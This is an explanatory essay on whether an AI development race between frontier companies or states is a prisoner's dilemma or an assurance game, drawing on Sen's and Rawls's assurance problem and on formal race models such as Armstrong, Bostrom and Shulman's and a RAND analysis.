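# The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and what each developer owes

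## What separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game?

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than one's rivals, in which a competitor may fall behind by taking time for safety. The main competitors are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time. These companies often say that they would slow down if their rivals did. Whether to believe them depends on what a company would do if its rivals did slow down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two models of this situation, with opposite predictions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested developer races whatever its rivals do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the same developer prefers to hold back as long as it can trust the others to do so too.

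The two games differ only in how a developer ranks two of the four possible outcomes. A developer in an assurance game would rather stop along with its rival than continue alone, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would rather continue alone and would use a rival's pause to get ahead. A company that says "we would stop if they stopped" is therefore claiming to be in an assurance game.

### Two developers, four outcomes

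Take two developers, A and B, of equal standing. Each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race (develop as fast as possible) or to restrain itself (hold back for the sake of safety). A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by a player's own lights. Profit may go into it, but so may reputation, or a wish that nobody comes to harm. By convention four letters stand for a player's payoffs:

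- T, the "temptation", for racing while the rival restrains itself
- R, the "reward", when both restrain themselves
- P, the "punishment", when both race
- S, the "sucker's payoff", for restraint while the rival races

A payoff table sets them out, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

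*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table of the same form for AI companies. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it lets that level slip. Cooperating companies can still compete in research and products. The paper acknowledges that the table simplifies a good deal, because real companies cut corners by degrees, sometimes unintentionally, and a rival may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping to an agreement.

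In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, for example T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint, so A should race. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint, so A should still race. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to anything the other player might do. Racing is dominant for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B too. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have gotten 3 if they had restrained themselves.

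The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story in which a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised the game and in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

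The argument does not require selfish players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, even noble ones, can face the same dilemma. A developer that wants above all for AI to go well, and believes AI is safest in its own hands, may rank the outcomes exactly as a profit-seeker would. The argument also does not require predicting what the rival will do, because A's own payoffs are enough to tell it that it should race.

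Now exchange the two highest numbers, so that R is 4 and T is 3, and leave the rest alone.

| Assurance game | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race, since 2 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. Neither choice is dominant any longer, so what A should do depends on what it expects B to do.

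The two games differ in their Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players race. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. In the assurance game, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. A player that stopped racing alone would fall from 2 to 0, and a player that abandoned mutual restraint alone would fall from 4 to 3. In an assurance game, then, an agreement between the developers could hold without enforcement if each believed the other would keep it, but a race could also continue indefinitely even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

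A game is an assurance game when R > T and P > S. The standard version also requires R > P, which makes mutual restraint the better equilibrium for both players.

The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but when a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without scruple. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms's address to the American Philosophical Association, gives a hunter 4 for hunting stag with a partner, 3 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. It finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's effort is wasted unless the other rows too. The hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so T and P are equal. In the table for A and B, T is above P because a developer that races alone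 presumably does better than one that races against a rival. This difference doesn't affect the logic as long as R is the highest payoff.

"Assurance game" is a later name, which Skyrms traces to a 1967 paper by the economist Amartya Sen, who was concerned with many people rather than two. The name fits because a hunter should hunt stag if he is certain his partner will too, and hare if he is certain his partner will desert.

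### How sure must a developer be?

Certainty is rare, and most of the time a developer has only a rough idea of what its rival will do. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will restrain itself. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

- restraint: p × R + (1 − p) × S
- racing: p × T + (1 − p) × P

Restraint is the better choice when the upper line comes to more than the lower one. Collecting the terms with p on one side and those with 1 − p on the other gives

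p × (R − T) > (1 − p) × (P − S).

On the left is what A gains by restraint if B turns out to restrain itself, weighted by the chance of that. On the right is what A loses by restraint if B turns out to race. Moving every p to the left gives p × ((R − T) + (P − S)) > P − S, and if the sum in the outer brackets is positive, A can divide by it. The result is the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice:

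**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

Strictly, at p\* itself the two choices pay the same, and above it restraint pays more.

In the assurance game above, P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so p\* is 2/3. If A is 80 percent confident that the other side will hold back, restraint has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A should hold back. At 50 percent, the expected payoffs are 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing, so A should race, although A would much prefer that nobody race.

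In the prisoner's dilemma, P − S is again 2, but R − T is now −1, so the formula gives 2 / (−1 + 2) = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of confidence in B's restraint is enough to make restraint A's better choice. Racing is A's dominant strategy because its expected payoff exceeds that of restraint by 2 − p, which is still 1 when A is certain of B's restraint.

In a prisoner's dilemma with a very strong temptation, the formula's denominator is negative, and dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. With T at 6 and the other payoffs unchanged, the formula gives −2, so the condition for restraint becomes p < −2, which no probability meets either. Someone who missed the reversal could wrongly conclude that any level of confidence is enough.

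Askell and colleagues start from the same comparison of expected payoffs and speak of "minimum trust thresholds". They identify five things that make cooperation more likely. One is higher trust (p). The other four are changes in payoffs that lower the threshold: a higher value on mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (T) and a worse result when everyone defects (P). In the assurance game above, raising R or S by one point, or lowering T or P by one point, reduces p\* from 2/3 to 1/2.

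The order of the four payoffs is enough to classify a race as a prisoner's dilemma. Calculating the threshold, which is how much confidence a developer needs, also requires knowing how far apart the payoffs are, and nobody has measured that for an AI company. Two races may both be assurance games with thresholds of 10 percent and 95 percent, and the one with the higher threshold may be almost as hard to stop as a prisoner's dilemma.

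### Why the worse equilibrium can win

Two rational developers in an assurance game may both race, even though both prefer mutual restraint, if neither knows what the other will do. A developer that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. A developer that races while its rival restrains itself gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of only 1, so racing is the safer choice for a developer that has no idea what its rival will do.

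An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either choice. Racing is risk-dominant when T + P is greater than R + S, or equivalently when p\* is above one half, as in the example, where T + P is 5 and R + S is 4. In Skyrms's hunt the threshold is 3/4, so a hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to desert as to stay will take the hare. Under maximin, a still more cautious rule, a player picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Since S is the lowest payoff, a player who follows maximin will race in every assurance game, however high R is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the rule suits contests in which the opponent gains from one's losses, but suits a stag hunt much less well, because a rational partner there may be happy to see one succeed. Even so, a developer that sees its competitor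 as an enemy is likely to reason by maximin.

Doubt also reinforces itself. A will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too, and B is making the same calculation about A. If A suspects that B does not trust it, A has reason to expect B to race, and so reason to race itself, even if neither company wants to get ahead of the other. The problem gets worse with more players. If a single racing company would spoil the benefits of restraint for all the rest, a developer with a two-thirds threshold and four rivals who decide independently needs to be about 90 percent sure of each of them.

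Skyrms studied how behaviour changes over time in large populations whose members copy the most successful strategy. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunting does best, so the few who hunt stag soon give up. Random changes of behaviour can tip the population out of either equilibrium, but when hare hunting is risk-dominant and such changes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Having people play only with their neighbours does not help, and may make cooperation break down faster. Letting players learn whom to deal with did help, in work Skyrms did with the mathematician Robin Pemantle. When players changed partners quickly and strategies slowly, stag hunters found one another, did well and were imitated.

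It is doubtful how far this carries over to AI. There are only a few frontier developers and they plan ahead, while these populations are large and their members mostly imitate each other, so the result may be too pessimistic. But AI companies can hardly use the remedy that worked for Skyrms and Pemantle, because even though a company can choose its partners, it can't choose its competitors.

### Greed, fear and the other games a race might be

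The two differences in the formula for p\* correspond to two motives for racing. Greed is T − R, what a developer gains by exploiting a rival's restraint. Fear is P − S, the loss it avoids by not being the only one to hold back. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) applies these terms to companies and stresses that they refer to payoff differences, not states of mind. They have the same meaning here, so a developer can have a fear motive even if its board is calm.

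In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer has two motives to race, greed (T is above R) and fear (P is above S). In an assurance game, it has only fear. If a developer is convinced that its rival will hold back, it has no remaining reason to race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it still has greed.

*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) sorts games with two players and two choices into four groups by the signs of greed and fear. Sorting also by whether the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing gives three further games.

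| Game | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | yes | both race |
| Assurance game | no | yes | both restrain themselves, or both race |
| Chicken | yes | no | one races, the other restrains itself |
| Deadlock | yes | yes | both race |
| Dominant restraint | no | no | both restrain themselves |

In chicken, the order is T > R > S > P. Each developer wants to race if the other will hold back, and to hold back if the other will race, because mutual racing is the worst outcome. In deadlock, racing is dominant and both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither has reason to regret the race, whatever its effect on everyone else. In harmony, restraint is dominant (R > T and S > P), so a developer holds back even if it is sure that its rival will race.

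The two sides may have different payoffs. Suppose A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and B has those of the assurance game. B would restrain itself if A did. But if B knows A's payoffs and thinks A is rational, B knows that A will race, so B's best reply is to race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this mixed case ends like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with both players worse off than under mutual restraint. The result is the same if B merely believes that A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. An onlooker who sees both companies racing therefore cannot tell from that alone which of them would have stopped if the other had.

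### Incentives or trust

The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines every developer that races, lowering its payoff by a fixed number of points whatever its rival does. In the example, T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. A fine of less than 1 point leaves racing dominant, and a fine of more than 2 points makes restraint dominant. A fine between 1 and 2 points produces an assurance game. For example, a fine of 1.5 lowers T to 2.5 and P to 0.5, which gives a threshold of one half. The developers no longer want to exploit each other, but each still has to believe that the other will hold back, so a moderate fine may not be enough to stop the race.

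In an assurance game, the payoffs already favour restraint, but the developers lack good evidence about each other. Sometimes one developer can solve this by visibly holding back first. If developer A knows that B's best reply is to hold back as well, A can safely go first. In a prisoner's dilemma, going first is useless because B would respond to A's restraint by racing. Hume described this predicament using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither expects the favour to be returned, and both lose their harvests.

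Openness matters for the same reason. Askell and colleagues argue that a company can raise others' confidence in it by sharing information about its intentions and actions. This makes them more likely to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to cooperate too. The cycle also runs in reverse, since a visible loss of trust on one side gives the other a reason to trust less.

They add that every change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, which is useful to anyone who does not know which game the developers are in. The fine of 1.5 points, for example, would cut the threshold in the example assurance game from 2/3 to 1/6. The reverse does not hold. Perfect mutual confidence would end the race in the assurance game without leaving anyone worse off, but in the prisoner's dilemma each developer would use it to get ahead.

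## What did Sen and Rawls mean by the assurance problem?

The distinction between a lack of incentives and a lack of trust comes from an argument about saving. Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) concerns the rate at which a society is willing to give up consumption now for more consumption later. Sen described two situations in which that rate can't be inferred from what people choose to save, because they may save very little even though they would all like everyone to save more.

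### Saving for people not yet born

Sen called the first situation the isolation paradox. In it, each person in a group decides whether to save for future generations. Karbowski (2016), in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, gives two conditions for the paradox. Each person does better by not saving, whatever the others do, but each would prefer everyone saving to no one saving. With only two people, this is the prisoner's dilemma.

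A person can want everyone in his society to save for future generations and still choose to save nothing himself. Suppose that 100 people can each give up one unit of consumption today for the benefit of future generations. One of them counts his own lost unit as a loss of 1 and each unit that another living person gives up as a loss of 0.1. He counts the future benefit of each unit saved, whoever saves it, as a gain of 0.4. If he saves, he gains 0.4 and loses 1, so he is 0.6 worse off whatever the other 99 do. If all 100 save, however, the future benefit is worth 40 to him, against a loss of 1 for his own sacrifice and 9.9 for everyone else's, so he is 29.1 better off than if nobody had saved. He would therefore vote for a law that made everyone save, but without the law he would save nothing. These choices are consistent because his sacrifice alone adds only one unit of saving, while under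 the law 99 other people save as well.

Karbowski, drawing on earlier work by Philibert, finds the same pattern in international climate negotiations. No state produces a large enough share of emissions to expect a direct benefit from cutting its own, so each hopes to avoid cuts while the others make them.

In the second situation, the assurance problem, a person now wants to save if everyone else does. Otherwise he still prefers not to save, and people still prefer universal saving to no saving. Suppose the man in the example would be ashamed to be the only person who had not saved, and counts that shame as a loss of 1. If the other 99 save, he saves too, because the shame would outweigh the 0.6 he loses by saving. If even one of them does not save, he would not be the only one, so he goes back to not saving.

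### A difference at one point

Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, puts both situations into one model. It has infinitely many identical players, so no single player's choice affects the total. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and γ is the share of players who cooperate, from 0 to 1. A player's payoff is u(C, γ) if he cooperates and u(D, γ) if he defects. Both payoffs rise with γ, since everyone benefits from cooperation by others. In both games u(D, γ) is greater than u(C, γ) at every γ below 1, so defecting is better as long as some share of the others defects. The games differ only at γ = 1:

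- in the isolation paradox, u(D, 1) > u(C, 1)
- in the assurance problem, u(C, 1) > u(D, 1)

To put numbers on this, let a defector get 4γ and a cooperator 4γ − 1, except that in the assurance problem a cooperator gets 5 when everybody cooperates. (Hammond lets the benefit of further cooperation diminish, which these straight lines ignore.)

| Share who cooperate (γ) | Defector, either game | Cooperator, isolation paradox | Cooperator, assurance problem |
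|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. As in the two-player games, solving the isolation paradox requires enforcement, here a penalty of more than 1 for defecting, while solving the assurance problem requires only confidence that the others will cooperate.

The players need a great deal of assurance, though. A player gains 1 by cooperating if everyone else does and loses 1 if anyone doesn't, so he will cooperate only if he thinks it more likely than not that everyone else will. If there were 1,000 other players and they decided independently, he would have to be about 99.93 percent sure of each one. On Sen's strict definition, then, an assurance problem in a large population is only slightly easier to solve by trust alone than an isolation paradox.

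Universal cooperation may also be the wrong goal. Hammond measures the players' average payoff as γ × u(C, γ) + (1 − γ) × u(D, γ). With the isolation numbers in the table, this equals 3γ, which is highest when everyone cooperates. But if each further cooperator adds less than the one before, the best share of people cooperating may be below 1. Hammond's example is voting, where beyond some turnout the benefit of one more vote is no longer worth the trouble of casting it. The best rule would then have each person cooperate with a certain probability.

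Hammond thinks a utilitarian, who judges rules by the welfare they produce, should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem. One way is to change what people care about, so that they might get a "warm glow" from contributing, or value the rule itself and want to see it kept. But even if people value the rule, a single player in a large population has a negligible effect on how widely the others keep it, so defecting may well remain dominant unless the payoff for cooperating jumps when everyone complies, as it does in the last column of the table.

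### Acting on preferences one does not have

Sen later proposed that people with prisoner's dilemma preferences may do better, judged by those same preferences, if they act as if they had the preferences of an assurance game (*Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen 1974). In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players who both act this way, and trust each other to do so, get 3 each instead of 2.

Acting on assurance preferences is also less risky than always cooperating. Someone who always cooperates gets 0 against a defector. Someone who acts on assurance preferences defects if he expects the other player to, and so gets 2. He gets 0 only if he wrongly expects the other player to cooperate.

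Sen used the same idea to express moral judgement. Economists often give each person a single ordering, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and use it to represent what he wants, what is good for him and what he will choose. Sen suggested ranking the orderings themselves. A man may have prisoner's dilemma preferences but judge that assurance preferences would be morally better, and perhaps that a preference for cooperating whatever others do would be better still. With only one ordering, an economist could describe this man as wanting to free-ride or as not wanting to, but could not describe the conflict between his wishes and his judgement.

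Elsewhere Sen calls the motive that could close this gap "commitment". *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) explains a commitment as a reason for acting that doesn't depend on what the person gains or loses by acting on it. Sen writes that it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A person may keep his side of a bargain out of commitment even when he knows he would be better off breaking it.

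Something like commitment seems necessary, because acting on assurance preferences benefits the two players jointly, while each player's real preferences still favour defecting. Once a player is confident that the other will cooperate, defecting would bring him 4 instead of 3. He would do best by convincing the other player that he acts on assurance preferences when he doesn't. Sen's proposal explains why two people would be glad if both had this disposition, but it is less clear that it gives a self-interested person a reason to keep the disposition when he could fake it. The philosopher Kurt Baier disagreed with Sen about the relation between rationality and morality, and Sen answered him in *Rationality and morality* (1977).

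Hammond considers a stranger way to reach the same result. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if one's choice influenced an outcome while knowing that it does not. Suppose a player in the isolation paradox acts as if 90 percent of the others would cooperate if he did, but only 10 percent if he defected. With the numbers in the table, he compares an expected payoff of 2.6 for cooperating with 0.4 for defecting, and cooperates. If everyone reasons like this, everyone cooperates, although defecting is still the dominant strategy. Hammond calls this "rational folly". But players who do not share the folly will defect and profit from those who do, and if too many defect, the others no longer have reason to cooperate either.

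### Why willing taxpayers need a tax collector

The philosopher John Rawls took the distinction from Sen, whom he credits in a footnote to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971). He applied it to public goods, which everyone in a given public receives in the same amount if anyone receives them at all. His standard example is national defence. A citizen gets the same protection whether or not he pays his taxes, and his payment is too small to affect the level of protection. He is therefore tempted to free-ride, taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others. Since everyone has the same temptation, Rawls concludes that the state must arrange for such goods and enforce payment.

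The argument so far is about self-interest, but Rawls calls it "a superficial view" that government is necessary only because people are selfish or unjust. He thinks that even in a country where everyone is ready to contribute, people will probably hold back their taxes unless they can count on one another to pay. A sense of justice, he writes, leads us to do our part in just schemes "when we believe that others, or sufficiently many of them, will do theirs". This is the conditional willingness of Sen's assurance problem, but with a weaker condition. Sen's savers save only if everyone else does, whereas Rawls's citizens will still pay if some others don't. Rawls doesn't say how many defectors they would tolerate.

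Rawls also uses Sen's terms somewhat differently. In Sen's paper, isolation and assurance are two games, and people's preferences determine which one they are in. In Rawls, they are two problems that a single public good can raise, one after the other. The isolation problem is to recognise situations in which individually rational decisions leave everyone worse off, and to find the binding agreement that would be best for all. Once people have agreed, each is willing to contribute if the others do, and the assurance problem is to assure them that the agreement is being carried out.

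In a note on the prisoner's dilemma, Rawls describes two prisoners who get one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Rawls remarks that their problem would be solved if they both knew that they were utilitarians, or that they both accepted the principles of justice. The two sentences add up to two years if both stay silent and to ten years in every other case. A utilitarian prisoner who wants to minimise the total should therefore stay silent if his partner does, and his silence adds nothing to the total if his partner confesses, so he hardly needs to know what his partner will do. By contrast, the willingness of Rawls's citizen to do his share depends on what he believes the others will do.

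Rawls uses the example of a voluntary income tax to explain why this belief requires a public authority. Even if citizens share a sense of justice and each wants to keep to the arrangement, they may suspect that some are not paying, and so be tempted not to pay themselves. Others who become aware of this temptation have more reason to be suspicious, and the scheme may eventually collapse. Suspicion is worse when nobody has the authority to interpret the rules, because people know how easily others can find reasons why the rules do not apply to them.

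An authority that interprets the rules and punishes violations removes people's grounds for suspecting that others will break them. Rawls calls this Hobbes's thesis, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a sovereign to keep the peace. In a just society the penalties would be mild, and the state might never have to impose them. They serve as "men's security to one another", and Rawls thinks that even a general belief that the sovereign is effective can provide much of this security.

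Enforcement thus serves a different purpose in the assurance problem than in the isolation paradox, where it has to change a person's own incentives. A willing taxpayer doesn't need a penalty to motivate him, but because the penalty applies to everyone else, it makes him more confident that they will pay. It can therefore be useful even if nobody ever incurs it.

However, Rawls recognizes that a coercive agency takes taxes to maintain and may wrongly interfere with people's liberty. Setting one up is rational only if these drawbacks are smaller than the loss of liberty from instability. He also argues that trust alone won't do, because a large community cannot be expected to have enough mutual confidence to make enforcement unnecessary. That is a good reason in the case of millions of taxpayers who can't inspect each other's returns, but a weaker one for a small group whose members can see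 what the others are doing.

### Trust in a just society

Rawls returns to the problem when he asks whether a "well-ordered" society would be stable. In such a society, institutions are just, and members accept the same principles of justice and know that the others accept them. He distinguishes two kinds of instability that could undermine it. The first comes from self-interest, since each person is tempted to shirk while others do their share. The second comes from doubt about whether others are doing their share. These correspond closely to greed and fear in the two-player games.

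Rawls says fear is especially strong when it is dangerous to follow the rules while others break them, as with disarmament agreements. When both sides are afraid, even people who are just may remain enemies permanently, although neither side wants to take advantage of the other.

Public institutions can deal with both kinds of instability at once, because penalties that remove the temptation to shirk also remove the reason to suspect others of shirking. Rawls holds that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have chosen to accept the benefits, and assurance is one of his reasons. If the duty bound only those who had accepted the benefits, citizens would have to wonder which of their neighbours were bound by it.

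But Rawls thinks that a shared sense of justice can achieve much the same result as Hobbes's sovereign. He concedes that a just scheme may not be an equilibrium, because a self-interested person may do best by cheating when everyone else acts fairly. A person with a strong enough sense of justice, however, regards doing his part as the right answer to others' fair conduct. In terms of the two-player games, he no longer wants to free-ride, because he prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator (R is above T).

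This leaves the fear of being exploited. People who are all just could still distrust each other, and they would then be in an assurance game in which each thinks the others are unlikely to cooperate. Rawls answers that in a well-ordered society everyone knows that the others have a sense of justice and that it normally governs what they do, so nobody has reason to think he must break the rules to protect himself. Such a society also tends to become more stable over time, up to a limit. People return good will, and when they see that others intend to do their share, they trust them more and become more willing to do their own. If someone breaks the rules, guilt tends to lead him to follow them again.

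Rawls also considers someone who professes the common principles but free-rides whenever he can, which is the same difficulty that Sen's proposal faces. Rawls thinks keeping up the pretence would be a psychological strain. Such a person also couldn't choose his victims, since cheating on his taxes would harm his friends along with everyone else. Rawls admits that these points assume a just society and have less force elsewhere. In most actual societies pretence may be little strain, because institutions are unjust and other people often behave badly too.

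Rawls also thinks that even a just society needs some enforcement. Public knowledge and confidence are "always imperfect" under normal conditions, so it is reasonable to keep some penalties, mainly to support citizens' trust in one another. For some people, given their aims and nature, having a sense of justice may not be a good. Rawls holds that society may still require them to comply, and that the more of them there are, the more it will have to rely on penalties.

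## Which payoffs make an AI race one game or the other?

In Sen's saving problem, the payoffs follow from what people want. In an AI race, they also depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as how much the winner would gain and how likely a race is to end in disaster. The formal models of AI races produce different games mainly because their builders chose different values for the same few quantities.

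### The prize and the fear of losing it

The case for a prisoner's dilemma rests on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this case before rejecting it. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Those who want to race for it, usually on behalf of the United States against China, make four assumptions:

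- Building AGI soon is feasible.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing or probably will.

The second assumption matters most. AGI could take over most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up economic and technological progress enormously, which would in time bring military superiority. If that is right, the stakes are so high that greed and fear both strongly favour racing. A country that races can win the advantage if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it must race too or risk living under the rival's domination.

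Supporters of racing can grant that AGI is dangerous but argue that research on making AI do what its designers intend may need the most capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. Slowing AI down would then slow safety research too, and mutual restraint (R) would be worth less than it seems. They add that it is better to get AGI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, sooner, and that AI may soon speed up AI research itself and turn a small lead into a large one.

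Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the same numbers as in the first prisoner's dilemma above. For them, only the order of the numbers matters.

### The first model of an AI race

Formal models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

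Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so this is the equilibrium safety level, capped at 1.

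With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of only one half, both choose full safety.

The case with a 50 percent risk has the main feature of a prisoner's dilemma, since both teams do worse by racing than they would if both chose full safety. Each team has a one-half chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-half chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With full safety on both sides, each would have the same chance of winning but an expected payoff of 0.5. However, Armstrong and colleagues' scale may make racing look more attractive than it is, because a disaster can never be worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. At full enmity the two outcomes are equally bad, so a team that expects to lose would be no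 worse off in a disaster.

### When does the cost outweigh the prize?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the problem to four quantities. They work at the RAND Corporation, and their players are two countries, such as the United States and China, which each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. Both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks alike, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The four quantities are:

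- A, the payoff of the country that gets AGI first
- B, the payoff of the other country, which still benefits from using AGI
- x, the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half
- c, the cost of catastrophic risk, which both countries bear in full if either accelerates

If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. The payoffs are therefore:

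- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Let G be (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is how much accelerating improves a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. Then greed (T − R) equals G − c, and fear (P − S) equals G. If G is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If G is less than c, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

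For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter, so that G is 2. If c is 1, then T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, then T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1, which makes it an assurance game. So the paper's title describes only one of the two games that its result covers.

The confidence threshold in this model is G/c. If G is 2, a country must be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back when c is 3, but only 10 percent sure when c is 20. When c is just above G, the race is barely an assurance game and the threshold is close to 1, so a country must be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

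Fear doesn't depend on c, because a single racer already causes all the harm. A country whose rival is racing will bear c whatever it does, so it may as well try to come first. Restraint is therefore never dominant in the model, however great the risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries made a catastrophe more likely than one did. They also apply c when the cautious country gets to AGI first. If c applied only when the racing country won, a cautious country could sometimes prevent the harm by winning, and in the example restraint would be dominant once c was above 8.

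Tan (2025) gives the disappearing cost a much larger role in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model the race is already under way, each side expects the other to press on, and the loser gets almost nothing. Both sides suffer a catastrophe whoever causes it, so its cost cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying. A larger catastrophe therefore does not deter the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss. This is a serious objection to the hope that danger alone will stop a race. But it concerns fear, the comparison of P with S. A country that trusts its rival to wait can avoid the catastrophe by waiting too, so the cost still affects its choice.

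Other assumptions in Abraham and colleagues' model could fail. If the second country to get AGI did better than the first, perhaps by learning from its mistakes, G would be negative and neither country would have a reason to race. If acceleration caused small accidents and a public backlash, it might not improve a country's chances by much. On the other hand, the model gives no value to having AGI sooner, so both countries always prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The round-by-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) form a deadlock instead, and mutual safety has a higher payoff over the whole race only if the maximum risk of disaster is above about 13 percent.

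### Does a bigger prize make the race more dangerous?

In the models so far, the prize and the risk are separate numbers, so one can grow while the other stays the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two rise together. For the sake of argument, they accept what supporters of racing assume, which is that artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care most about their survival. They derive three dangers to the winner itself from these assumptions.

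One danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a racing state's rivals would see its project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before the project was finished. The racing state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win the race themselves. Ignorance of the stakes contradicts the assumption that states know what superintelligence can do. A project that needs so much energy and equipment is unlikely to stay secret. And if the rivals think they can win, the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

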